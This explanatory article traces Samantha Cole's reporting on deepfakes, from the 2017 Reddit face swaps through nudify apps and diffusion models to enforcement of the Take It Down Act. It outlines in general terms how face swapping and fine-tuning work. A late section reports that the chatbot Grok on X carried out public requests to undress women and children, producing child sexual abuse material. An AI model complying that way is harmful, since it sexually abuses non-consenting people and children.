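# Samantha Cole's accounts of deepfakes, from the 2017 face swaps to generative AI

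## The first reports of 2017 and 2018 and what they predicted

A deepfake is an image, video or recording of a real person that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence. The word began in 2017 as a username on Reddit, a site of user-run forums called subreddits, and at first meant a pornographic video with a famous woman's face on the performer's body. People made these videos with face swaps, in which a neural network trained on many pictures of one person puts that person's face on someone else's body in a video. The videos are a form of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of a person, photographed or synthetic, that are made or shared without that person's consent. Later fakes also came from diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by text or another picture. Nudify apps, which turn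 a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, also came later.

Samantha Cole reported on the first deepfakes for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, and later co-founded the news site 404 Media. According to 404 Media's *Samantha Cole* page, she covers sexuality, the adult industry, online culture and AI there.

### How Motherboard found the user "deepfakes"

The story started with a tip on Twitter, where someone had noticed a Reddit user putting celebrities' faces onto porn performers' bodies with AI. Cole recalled this two months later in Science Friday's *The Reality-Distorting Tools Of The Future* (2018), a public radio interview. The user called himself "deepfakes", from deep learning and fake photos. He posted to r/CelebFakes, where members had for years shared Photoshopped stills of the same kind, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). He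 answered Cole only in Reddit direct messages, and only briefly. In a 2018 essay for Vice magazine, Cole guessed that what he had made "got too large for his comfort".

Cole's first report ran on December 11, 2017, under the headline "AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All Fucked". A research society's news site reposted it that week as *Use of accessible, open-source AI to create fake pornography raises concerns*. The report's main example was a video with the face of Gal Gadot, the star of *Wonder Woman*. The same user had also posted videos with the faces of Scarlett Johansson, Maisie Williams, Taylor Swift and Aubrey Plaza. Cole noted that a box sometimes appeared around Gadot's face where the original image showed through, and that the mouth and eyes didn't quite match the words. The video seemed believable at a glance, Cole wrote, but would not fool anyone who looked closely.

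The flawed video was worth reporting because it had taken so little to make. The user described himself as a programmer with an interest in machine learning, not a professional researcher. His software relied on open-source libraries, including Google's TensorFlow, and his pictures came from Google image search, stock photos and YouTube. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told Cole that a decent consumer graphics card could do the processing in hours and an ordinary processor in days.

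Cole asked the user whether he had thought about consent, revenge porn and blackmail. He replied that people with bad motives can use any technology and that nobody can stop them. He compared his work to the digital reconstruction of the actor Paul Walker in *Furious 7*, and said it was not a bad thing for more average people to take up machine learning research. Grace Evangeline, a porn performer, told Cole that fake sex scenes take away a celebrity's consent. Alia Janine, a retired porn performer, told her that the videos disrespected the performers in the original footage as well as the actresses.

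### FakeApp and the move to private women

Accounts differ on when fans opened r/deepfakes, the subreddit devoted to the practice. Motherboard put it in the weeks after the December discovery, while Timothy Anderson, of Stanford University's electrical engineering department, dates it to November 2, 2017. If Anderson is right, press attention enlarged a community that was already forming before any reporter wrote about it.

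In January another Reddit user, "deepfakeapp", released FakeApp, a program that let people who could not write code run the face-swapping algorithm. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* dates the release to early in the month, while Cole dates it to the middle. Motherboard published its second report, "We Are Truly Fucked: Everyone Is Making AI-Generated Fake Porn Now", on January 24, according to the online timeline *Deepfakes Chronologie*. A day later, The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by AI* (2018) reported that the subreddit had 15,000 members. Within two weeks it had close to 90,000. FakeApp and worldwide press coverage arrived almost together, so these figures can't show which of them attracted the new members.

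By then some people were passing the videos off as real. Sophos News (2018), run by the security company Sophos, described a celebrity porn site that presented a fake clip of the actress Emma Watson as a never-before-seen video from a private collection.

The next targets were women who were not public figures. In its December report, Motherboard had raised the possibility that an amateur would make a fake sex tape of someone they wanted to harass. Less than seven weeks later, on January 26, Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) summarised a new Motherboard report on people who were scraping photographs from social media accounts to make videos of women they knew. The notice for a Vice podcast with Cole later that year mentions high school girlfriends among these women. Cole also spoke to a minor YouTube celebrity who learned of a deepfake of herself when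 viewers of middle-school age found it and asked whether it was really her.

### The bans of early 2018

Gfycat, a host for short looping clips that many deepfake makers preferred, began deleting the videos in January. Trusted Reviews' *Fake celebrity porn banned from its creators' top hosting site* quotes the company's statement to Motherboard, which cited a general right to remove content it found objectionable. The chat platform Discord also acted. On February 7, The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) reported the next two bans, by Twitter and Pornhub.

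Motherboard's questions prompted some of the platforms' responses. In Vice's *Twitter Is the Latest Platform to Ban AI-Generated Porn*, Cole described asking Twitter about an account devoted to deepfakes, which the company suspended within hours. Discord, Gfycat and Pornhub had announced their positions within hours of first hearing about the practice. Reddit, where deepfakes had started, had by then left Motherboard's requests for comment unanswered for 12 days.

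On February 7, just over eight weeks after the first article, Reddit closed r/deepfakes and split an existing rule in two to give "involuntary pornography" its own policy. Some members had expected to be safe because other companies hosted the files. Reddit also closed r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, which predated deepfakes and featured Photoshopped stills, but it left up several subreddits for non-pornographic face swaps.

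Enforcement was patchy. In April, The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* (2018) relayed BuzzFeed reporter Charlie Warzel's finding that a search for "deepfake" on Pornhub's homepage easily turned up more than 70 of the videos. In June, Motherboard found some of the best-known early fakes still at their original addresses on Gfycat, as it reported in Vice's *Gfycat’s AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn’t Working*.

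### Who predicted what

Forecasts appear throughout this coverage. They came from several people, though later writers have tended to credit them all to Cole or to Motherboard. Some are in Cole's own reporting. Others come from experts whom Motherboard quoted in January, and they survive in other outlets' summaries, including one by International Business Times and a discussion on MetaFilter, *AI-Generated Fake/Revenge Porn is Becoming Increasingly Easy to Do* (2018). The rest come from two radio interviews that Cole gave in February. NPR's Scott Simon conducted the first, which the member station WCLK (2018) dates to February 3 and which KQED's *Deepfakes* also carries. The second was the *Science Friday* programme of February 16, on which Cole appeared with the technologist Aviv Ovadya and the forensic scientist Siwei Lyu.

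| Date | Speaker | Prediction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2017 | Cole | Making believable videos of people doing and saying things they never did is about to become "trivially easy" | Cole |
| December 11, 2017 | Alex Champandard, AI researcher | Within a few months people will be unable to tell forgeries from real footage | Cole |
| January 24, 2018 | "deepfakeapp", creator of FakeApp | Users will choose a video, download a ready-made face model and swap the face with one button | Sophos News |
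| January 24, 2018 | Peter Eckersley, computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation | Easy tools with faultless results will be widespread in a year or two | International Business Times |
| January 24, 2018 | Motherboard's report | An app this easy could have "society-changing impacts", with political speeches among the things people will fake | *AI-Generated Fake/Revenge Porn is Becoming Increasingly Easy to Do* |
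| February 3, 2018 | Cole | Anyone can be a target if enough pictures of them exist, and politicians are easy targets | KQED |
| February 7, 2018 | Motherboard's report | Reddit's ban will not make the practice disappear | Vice |
| February 16, 2018 | Cole | Video may stop working as proof that something happened, and a fake need not be very believable to pass as true | Science Friday |
| February 16, 2018 | Aviv Ovadya | A faked recording of a president ordering an attack could provoke a real one | Science Friday |

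Cole set no deadlines, but Champandard and Eckersley gave dates for their forecasts, which makes theirs the easiest to prove wrong. The one-button line differs from these forecasts because it was a developer's plan for his own product.

Cole's own claims about ease of use were more cautious than the headlines. According to the January headline, "everyone" was making fake porn, and The Register quoted this as Cole's own summary. Three weeks later, on *Science Friday*, the host Ira Flatow reported that the programme's staff had tried to paste his face onto Humphrey Bogart's in *Casablanca* and got an ugly result. Cole agreed that it was hard and took patience, some knowledge of AI, a huge set of face pictures and a powerful graphics processor: "it's accessible and it's democratized, but I'm not going to say it's easy." The December line about trivial ease must therefore count as a forecast,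 because Cole did not think it described the tools of early 2018.

Cole's claim about video as evidence was also narrower than it sounds in paraphrase. She told Flatow that video had long been a "gold standard of truth", "maybe not legally, but definitely in our minds". She was worried about sharing rather than courts, because people watch five seconds of something and pass it on, and after a million shares it is accepted as what happened. In the full transcript, she says of the old trust in video that "now maybe that's not the case", but the condensed highlights on the same page omit the "maybe".

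The most dramatic political scenarios came from people other than Cole. Ovadya supplied the missile attack and the comparison with a failed state, and at the end of January Engadget (2018) warned of a world in which nothing on the internet could ever be trusted. On NPR, Cole made the practical point that politicians, like celebrities and porn performers, have many pictures of themselves in public. Cole complained in the magazine essay that news outlets had "blitzed straight past sex and consent" to reach fake news. That fairly describes much of the coverage, but Motherboard contributed to it. Its January report brought up political speeches, and Cole brought up fake news in both radio interviews.

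Cole had less to say about remedies. Cole told NPR that celebrities might sue over the misuse of their image, but that the average person had little recourse because revenge porn laws lacked the right language. On *Science Friday*, Cole thought that improving existing laws would be enough and that bans would only drive the makers to more scattered places on the web. Cole called detection software "an option" and left the argument about it to the other guests. Lyu's team was looking for the faint changes in skin colour that a heartbeat causes in real footage. Ovadya objected that anyone with access to a working detector could use it to train software to make better fakes.

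### Where Cole has looked back

Cole's later views are spread over pieces of different kinds. Some are Cole's own prose, and others are conversations or newsroom work with colleagues.

- **2018:** a first-person essay in the Privacy & Perception issue of Vice magazine, written within months of the events. It argues that deepfakes began as a way for men to use women's bodies without consent.
- **2022:** *How Sex Changed the Internet and the Internet Changed Sex*, a book-length history.
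- **2024:** two articles from 404 Media. 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet* is a news analysis from the week after sexual AI images of the singer spread on Twitter. The other article concerns sex workers.
- **May 2025:** a podcast conversation, from the month in which Mr. Deepfakes closed. That site, open since 2018, was the largest for nonconsensual deepfake pornography.
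- **2026:** an article on Grok, the chatbot built into X (formerly Twitter); a second radio interview with Science Friday, "Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?"; and a series from the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster.

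## How making a fake became cheap and easy

Cole forecast in December 2017 that convincing fakes would become trivially easy to make. They did, but it took years, and later techniques contributed more than the face swap. FakeApp had removed the need to write code, but its users still had to supply the training pictures, as The Next Web noted in January 2018, and this turned out to be the hard part. Cole wrote in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* (2018) that amateurs were making their own videos "with varying success", and a good one needed a large collection of pictures of one woman. Later techniques cut that collection to about 20 pictures, and then to one.

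### Face swapping and DeepFaceLab

A face swap starts from two sets of pictures, one of the person whose face will appear (A) and one of the performer in the video (B). *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a network with one encoder, $E$, and two decoders, $D_A$ and $D_B$. The encoder turns a picture of a face, $x$, into a compact set of numbers, and each decoder turns such numbers back into one person's face. In training, the software adjusts all three until each person's pictures survive the round trip:

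$$D_A(E(x_A)) \approx x_A \qquad D_B(E(x_B)) \approx x_B$$

The software uses the same encoder for both people, so the encoder's output comes to represent features that any face has, such as pose and expression, while each decoder holds the features of one person. To make the fake, the software encodes a frame of the performer, B, and rebuilds the face with A's decoder, $D_A(E(x_B))$. The result is A's face with B's expression, which the software blends into the frame.

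If A's pictures include no profiles, the decoder cannot rebuild the face in profile. Hands or other objects in front of the face spoil the result unless someone masks them out. A trained network also works for only one pair of faces, so each new target requires another set of pictures and more training. Cole said on NPR in 2018 that anyone could be a target if enough pictures of them existed, which was accurate for this technique.

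Many makers settled on DeepFaceLab, a free, open-source program. Petrov, Gao and colleagues described it as the dominant framework for face swapping in their paper *DeepFaceLab* (2020). According to its project page, more than 95 percent of deepfake videos were made with it, a figure that Motherboard could not verify. In VICE's *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’* (2022), Emanuel Maiberg, Cole's colleague at Motherboard and later a co-founder of 404 Media, reported that independent programmers had developed the software together with members of Mr. Deepfakes. The project page directed newcomers to that site's forum for the main guide. The site's operator appeared under a pseudonym in the 2020 paper's online author list. Kunlin Liu, the Chinese university researcher who submitted the paper, told Motherboard that the operator had contributed by running "a huge forum" about the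 software.

DeepFaceLab was also used to make the Tom Cruise impersonations that went viral on TikTok in 2021, and Disney hired another DeepFaceLab user after that person's deepfake of Mark Hamill became popular. Nikolay Chervoniy, one of the developers, told Motherboard, "How people use that tool is not our responsibility." The user "deepfakes" had given Cole much the same answer in 2017.

In the last part of *The Trump Admin's Signal Clone Was Hacked*, a May 2025 episode of 404 Media's podcast with Cole and two other colleagues, Maiberg said that DeepFaceLab was "pretty much entirely" the product of the Mr. Deepfakes forum, a stronger claim than his 2022 article supports. He also linked DeepFaceLab to fraud through an offshoot, a popular program for changing one's face during a live video call. The same group developed that program in a Telegram channel that grew out of the site. Maiberg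 added that by then people had many easier tools to choose from.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image from a written description, a picture or both. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) explain in *Deepfakes on Demand* that, during training, the software adds noise to ordinary pictures and the network learns to remove it, which later lets it make a picture from pure noise. Because the output is a complete new image, the maker no longer needs a video to put a face into.

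General image generators are weak at reproducing a particular person's likeness. Their training data may contain many pictures of a film star but few or none of a given private person. Makers get round this by fine-tuning, or training the model further on pictures of one person. A newer form of fine-tuning leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small add-on, which other people can download. Hawkins and colleagues found makers who reported using as few as 20 pictures, and a tutorial that promised results in 15 minutes. Many of these generators are "open", meaning anyone can download one and run it at home, where no company can refuse a request.

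Some video models can animate a single photograph. Cui, Wu and Zhang collected 8,203 videos from the anonymous forum 4chan for *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). Almost all were sexual fakes, and most lasted between five and eight seconds. Length and cost still limit this method. On one commercial service, a clip costs about 17 times as much as a picture.

### Nudify apps and chatbots

A nudify app needs only one photograph of its target. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the steps in Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026), an interview he shared with Cole. The software finds the person and removes everything from the neck down, leaving the head and background unchanged. An image generator, usually trained further on explicit material, then fills the gap with a nude body or one in a bikini. A chatbot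 with an image editor can similarly redraw part of a photograph from a typed instruction.

The person stays recognisable because the face is real, but the body is invented. The method fails where training pictures are scarce. Farid said that these tools usually work only on women, because most of the training pictures show women, and noted that Cole had reported this before. In 2019 Motherboard tested DeepNude, an early nudify app, on dozens of images. According to Dazed, it gave a man a vulva and worked best on photographs that already showed a lot of skin. Peter Eckersley had expected easy, faultless tools within a year or two. DeepNude arrived in that time and was easy to use, but its results had flaws.

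### Cole's descriptions side by side

Cole has described the work several times, once in an article that 404 Media's reporters wrote jointly.

| Time described | Pictures of the target | Equipment | Skill and effort | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Thousands | Powerful computing hardware | A lot of time and patience | Not given | 404 Media article, 2024 (joint) |
| 2017–2018 | Not given | Advanced gaming computer | Some coding and a night's work | Not given | Cole on Science Friday, 2026 |
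| Commissions on Mr. Deepfakes | Not given | None for the buyer | None for the buyer | Up to $1,500 | Cole on the 404 Media podcast, 2025 |
| 2024 | Not given | Online tools or open-source software | Easy to use, with communities that teach newcomers | Free for the online tools | 404 Media article, 2024 (joint) |
| 2026 | One | A phone | Downloading an app | Not given | Cole on Science Friday, 2026 |

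Both accounts of 2017 and 2018 are recollections, but they agree with what Cole said on the radio in February 2018.

The prices are harder to compare, because the $1,500 was the most anyone paid for a custom deepfake and a phone app may return only a still picture. But Cui and colleagues cite earlier research that found nudify services charging as little as six cents an image. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* that makers no longer need money or technical skill. Cole said on the podcast that "middle schoolers are doing it on their phones."

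### Counting models, apps and targets

Independent counts support Cole's account of ease, although most of them measure tools rather than fakes. Hawkins and colleagues found that by December 2024 the model-sharing site Civitai held 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by their makers, and that users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. One download could lead to no images or to thousands. At least one person with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also examined 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, another model library, and found that 96 percent depicted women. Only 14.5 percent of the Civitai models carried the tag "sexy", but the site banned sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason to leave the tag off.

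Skill still matters, but a few skilled people do the difficult part and everyone else downloads or requests the result. Just 2,804 accounts had uploaded all of those Civitai models, and one account had uploaded 975. Cui and colleagues found that a small group of makers also kept the exchange on 4chan going, the busiest of whom produced 780 items. FakeApp's creator had planned much the same division of labour in 2018.

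Deleting the models has had limited effect. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

Nudify apps reach far more people. In January 2026, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* counted 55 in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. In April, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reported that the apps it found had been downloaded 483 million times and had earned more than $122 million in total. Thirty-one of them were rated suitable for minors. The download and revenue totals cover both stores, though AlgorithmWatch attributes the downloads to Apple's alone. The totals also overstate the abuse, because they include everyone who installed one of the apps, many of which have other uses.

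Face swapping is still part of this market, now as a phone feature. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two app stores and could make nonconsensual nudes with 109 of them, the news site Indicator reported.

Evidence from schools is thinner. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15 percent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13 percent of British teenagers had "experienced" a sexually explicit deepfake. The American students had not necessarily been targets themselves, and neither figure shows how many pupils make deepfakes. The surveys make Cole's remark about middle schoolers plausible but don't confirm it.

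Cui and colleagues gathered 24,105 sexual fakes from 4chan over 41 days between January and March 2026. People who were not celebrities appeared in 55.8 percent of them, and in 60.3 percent of the videos. The researchers contrast this with 4.7 percent in earlier work, but the gap exaggerates the change because Mr. Deepfakes, a main subject of that work, allowed only celebrity targets. The AI system that sorted celebrities from others was also right about only 88 of the 100 images checked, so the true share could be above or below half. Requests for fakes of private people outnumbered those for celebrities by nearly three to one, which is clearer evidence of what users want.

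Makers of fakes were already targeting private women in January 2018. At that time they had to find "enough pictures", the condition in Cole's forecast, but now they need only one.

### Whether people can spot a fake

Farid's laboratory shows people images and plays them recordings, half of them real and half fake. Farid told Science Friday in January 2026 that people do no better than chance on still images. He said listeners also mistake a cloned voice for the real person. People did slightly better than chance on video, but Farid expected that advantage to disappear within six months. In December 2017, Alex Champandard had predicted that this would take only a few months, which was far too early, since the tools of 2018 and 2019 still failed visibly.

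Farid gave no scores in the interview, and his team was still finishing the video study. He is chief science officer of GetReal, a company that detects fakes. He also has some connection to Cole's reporting, because 404 Media's journalists have consulted him regularly since 2017, as Maiberg wrote in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality* (2026).

In ordinary life people also judge a picture by its context. Maiberg (2026), in *Subtlefakes*, recalled that the Gal Gadot video's realism had shocked Motherboard's reporters but had never fooled them, because a film star was unlikely to have made porn. In August 2026 he described newer images on X that lack this clue. Some people alter a real red-carpet photograph of an actress to make her dress more revealing or change her pose. Others generate an entire gym selfie. Maiberg, who examines AI images for work, doubted that he would notice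 these fakes while scrolling.

Most of the accounts that post these images are verified, and X pays them according to how many people see their posts. Maiberg also thinks the images are easier to produce than fake nudes, because nudify services still involve some friction. He doesn't count the images or test how many people believe them, so their reach is uncertain. But his examples show that a milder fake can be more deceptive, even when the technology is the same.

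### What the first reports did not foresee

The forecasts of 2017 and 2018 were mostly for better face swaps. FakeApp's creator wanted to reduce the process to one button, which is roughly what the phone apps now offer. None of the forecasts included a generator that could produce a picture from a typed sentence. Such generators became widely available in 2022, when OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the open model Stable Diffusion appeared, and they removed the need for a source video and for most of the skill.

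Early reporters on deepfakes also assumed that people would have to look for the software. Cole told Science Friday in 2026 that companies now advertise nudify apps on social media. When the Tech Transparency Project typed related words into the search boxes of Apple's and Google's app stores, both stores showed ads for nudify apps and suggested searches that led to more of them.

X built an image generator, Grok, into its social network. Farid said this "centralized the creation, the distribution, and eventually the normalization" of the images. In 2018 a maker had to collect pictures of a woman, train a neural network and find a site that would host the video. In January 2026, X users could reply to a woman's post with an instruction to Grok, and the altered picture appeared underneath it.

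## Why the abuse continued: consent, demand and platforms

Cole has always given more weight to why people want to make deepfakes than to the cheap tools that let so many do it. In the 2018 Vice essay, Cole recalled watching hours of clips in forums where members criticised each other's glitches and compared training times. They talked about the women, none of whom had agreed to appear, as sets of data. Cole blamed a sense of entitlement that men reinforce in one another on male-dominated sites, where making fake porn passes for an innocent hobby. News outlets lost sight of this when they hurried on to fake news, and Cole warned that forgetting it would have worse consequences than anyone could predict.

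Cole had read the forums closely, but this is her interpretation, and her essay quotes only one maker. Hawkins and colleagues also found that nearly all the targets are women, but their counts can't show why makers choose them.

### The second person in a deepfake

404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind* extended Cole's argument about consent to porn performers. Cole wrote that there are "at least two people in every deepfake", the one whose face is added and the one whose face is covered up. The second is almost always someone who makes a living from porn and chooses carefully who gets to see that work. Journalists usually treat the first as the only victim. Lawmakers were proposing federal rules on AI images at the time, and Cole wanted them to remember both people.

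Counting two people, one for the face and one for the body, fits the face swap best. A nudify app does not show any particular performer's body, but developers train it on explicit material, so a single fake may draw on pictures of many people whom nobody could now identify. A law that protects identifiable people would help the woman whose face appears, but probably not the people in the training data.

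### Political fakes and sexual fakes

Cole also wrote in the essay on sex workers that deepfake technology had always been used mainly for sexually explicit material, ahead of disinformation. There is no complete count of deepfakes, so one can only check this claim against partial counts.

Deepfakes are now used for political deception. Fake images of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in custody circulated in January 2026, after the United States had captured him. The most detailed recent case is in *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), which documents a network of 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts aimed mainly at Canadians. The people behind the network took videos of real influencers, added AI voices and altered the lips to match new scripts. One account took 21 seconds of video of an American woman talking about dating and made her appear to discuss tariffs and a referendum in Alberta.

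Between August 7 and November 4, 2026, the network posted 3,201 videos, which got 22.1 million plays. Its most-viewed story, about an invented 48-hour ultimatum from President Trump, had 5.1 million views. These counts don't show how many viewers believed the videos. TikTok put an AI-generated label on only 4 percent of the videos made from creators' footage. Steel concludes that the operators are almost certainly outside North America but does not know what they want.

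Mr. Deepfakes had 1.5 billion views in about seven years, or more than half a million a day, while the Canadian political network averaged about 245,000 a day. Sites may count views differently, and comparing one pornographic site with one political network can't show which use is larger overall. The download totals for nudify apps tend to support Cole's view. Still, the political network is more than a distraction, because within three months it reached almost half the daily views of the largest deepfake porn site.

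The influencers had not consented either, so Cole's argument applies to them too. In 2018 Cole called politicians easy targets, but this network mostly used the faces of people viewers might trust as ordinary creators. This deception is more routine and takes fewer resources than the faked order to attack that Aviv Ovadya had imagined.

### Mr. Deepfakes

Discussing the closure of Mr. Deepfakes on 404 Media's podcast in May 2025, Cole said that the problem "was never really about the platforms or the tools". The real issue, Cole said, was demand from people who feel comfortable doing this in the open without anyone's consent. The site's history supports only part of that claim.

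The site opened in 2018, soon after Reddit and other platforms had banned deepfakes. Many of the people they had removed gathered there, although Cole had expected the bans to drive makers to more scattered parts of the web. Its front page looked like Pornhub's, with categories and tags, and it had a forum where members commissioned videos and improved their methods. At its peak, the site had 43,000 videos and 4,000 creators.

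Mr. Deepfakes went offline for about a day in the spring of 2025, then came and went in different regions. In May a notice on the site said that an unnamed "critical service provider" had ended its service permanently and that lost data made it impossible to continue. Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act, a law against nonconsensual intimate imagery. Cole wondered whether the provider had started to clean up in anticipation of the law, but thought the reason would probably remain a mystery. Cole added that sites in this position usually move to a more tolerant company. The operators of Mr. Deepfakes apparently had no backup, so poor record-keeping may have contributed as much to the closure as the provider's decision.

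Cole had "no doubt" that the site's users would move elsewhere, probably to Telegram, because some of them had been paying their rent with money from deepfakes. She also thought the closure would do some good, because it removed a major way of making money from deepfakes and because a community loses members each time it has to migrate. Maiberg thought much of the activity had already moved to Telegram before the site closed.

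The supply continued. Cui and colleagues found a busy exchange on 4chan in early 2026. Cole (2026) reported in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* that Farid and two Lancaster University researchers, Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan, searched for websites hosting AI-generated nonconsensual imagery in February and March of that year and found 88. Most of the material showed female celebrities, along with women in politics and activism. Demand clearly outlasted Mr. Deepfakes, but neither team followed the site's former members, so it is unknown whether the same people regrouped.

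The same study makes it harder to say that the problem was never about platforms. The researchers looked up which companies served the 88 sites, and five dominated:

- Cloudflare supplied the largest share of services, including hosting and content delivery.
- Google supplied security certificates and advertising space to most of the sites.
- Namecheap was the main seller of domain names.
- WordPress was the most common system for managing content.
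- Proton ran mail servers.

All five companies forbid illegal use of their services. Google told Cole that it could not investigate without a list of the domains. WordPress replied that it is open-source software and hosts nothing, but Farid pointed out that WordPress.com, a related business, does host websites. Some companies have more power than others to close a site, since replacing a certificate is easier for an operator than replacing a host that holds the only copy of the files. But Mr. Deepfakes, which had survived for seven years after the social networks banned its members' work, closed when one supplier left.

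Sites that sell nudify services depend on large companies too. Indicator reviewed 85 of them for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and found that they still had access to mainstream infrastructure providers. Many now sell short explicit videos made from one photograph and charge by subscription or in coins, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*. Farid argued on Science Friday that card companies and advertisers could take these businesses offline by withdrawing.

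### Grok on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users used Grok to digitally undress women and children in public replies. At least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

Grok's image tool had been able to do this since its launch, and victims had already complained, Fedorczyk writes in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, a comment published by Oxford University. Grok's video generator had also produced sexual fakes of celebrities when it was new. According to Masnick (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, Elon Musk, who owns X, drew attention to the trend by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini. On January 3, Musk warned that people who made illegal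 content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X then restricted image-making to paying subscribers. By January 15, it had announced new measures that it said would stop the Grok account from creating intimate images. The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed the step but continued its investigation.

In 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026), Cole called the Grok abuse "an escalation of the way it's always been". Cole argued that sharing a synthetic nude is much the same behaviour as sharing a photograph stolen from someone's private account. She told Science Friday that Twitter was full of abuse images before Musk bought it and before generative AI, and that its staff had been slow to remove them. After the sale, the company gutted its moderation.

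Farid agreed in the same interview that the technology was old, and thought the only new thing was that X had combined creation with distribution. But he called the episode preventable and foreseeable, because many of the requests that Grok carried out would fail in ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.

Farid has the better case on the scale of the abuse. It grew over a few weeks in December because men on X learned that Grok would make these images in the feed, and others learned it from seeing the images, not because men had become much more hostile to women. Cole described this spread too. But Farid gave no test results for the other chatbots, and someone ChatGPT refuses can still download a nudify app. Safeguards can keep a large company from supplying the images and showing them to the target, but they don't change people's desire to make them.

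In the interview, Cole wanted stricter app stores, guardrails and good laws, and asked why Apple, which is strict about pornography, still offered the Grok app. For the long term, she proposed less stigma around sex work and early, age-appropriate teaching about consent, which she said might get somewhere "in like 10 to 15 years", though she offered no evidence for that timetable.

Taken literally, Cole's 2025 claim that it was "never really about the platforms" contradicts these proposals. But she added on the podcast that she wished the platforms and toolmakers would do better. Both interviews fit a narrower reading, in which demand causes the abuse and companies affect how many people can take part and how far the images travel. The evidence supports this reading. It also fits what targets often tell Cole they want most, which is for the images to stop spreading, something better teaching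 can't achieve for people whose pictures are already online.

### Two forecasts and the Take It Down Act

After the Taylor Swift images of January 2024, Cole and Maiberg wrote for 404 Media that such pictures would not stop "until something far worse happens". Two years later, Cole told Science Friday that if no one was held accountable for the Grok episode, "it's a free-for-all". She said even a suspension from the app store would be a very basic penalty.

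The main American response is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It is the first federal law to criminalize publishing, or threatening to publish, AI-generated nonconsensual intimate imagery. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the removal requirement on May 19, 2026, and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). Fines can reach $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

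It is still hard to judge whether the 48-hour rule works. In CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*, experts questioned the FTC's resources and priorities. Farid objected that the law leaves victims to police the internet for their own images. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, explains what people can do when a platform misses the deadline, but not how often that happens.

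James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, was sentenced to 15 years in prison on September 8, 2026, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). Strahler had posted more than 700 images to a website devoted to child sexual abuse, threatened women with real and fake pictures, and gone back to harassing his victims after an earlier arrest on state charges. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children, so his sentence is not a guide to the penalty for a deepfake alone.

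By July, federal prosecutors had won three cases involving manipulated images, all against people who had targeted several women. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) cites the news site Court Watch, which questioned whether the law can do much against a classmate or former boyfriend who makes a fake of one woman. That is the kind of abuse the phone apps have made easiest. In June, the Justice Department also seized websites that carried fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

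Grok has drawn a broad response, but action against the company has been slow. The British government announced that it would bring into force an existing offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes without consent. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator opened its investigation of X on January 12 and that the case was still open on October 14. By then Ofcom was preparing to decide whether X had broken the law, and X had tightened its age checks. Yet Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to Reuters reporting cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported that Ofcom has also said current law limits what it can do about chatbots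 that are not part of a social network.

The European Union's ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had, and treats the European Commission's investigation of Grok as the test. In the United States, a number of people are suing xAI, which makes Grok. xAI has sued one of its users, and police have arrested others, in some cases after reports from X.

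Cole had said there would be a free-for-all if nothing happened. Some punishment has followed, but it has reached individual users sooner than the company that built the tool. App stores have also changed less than Cole wanted. In January, Cole and Farid both said Grok was still in Apple's store because of Musk's power. In April, the Tech Transparency Project was still finding nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

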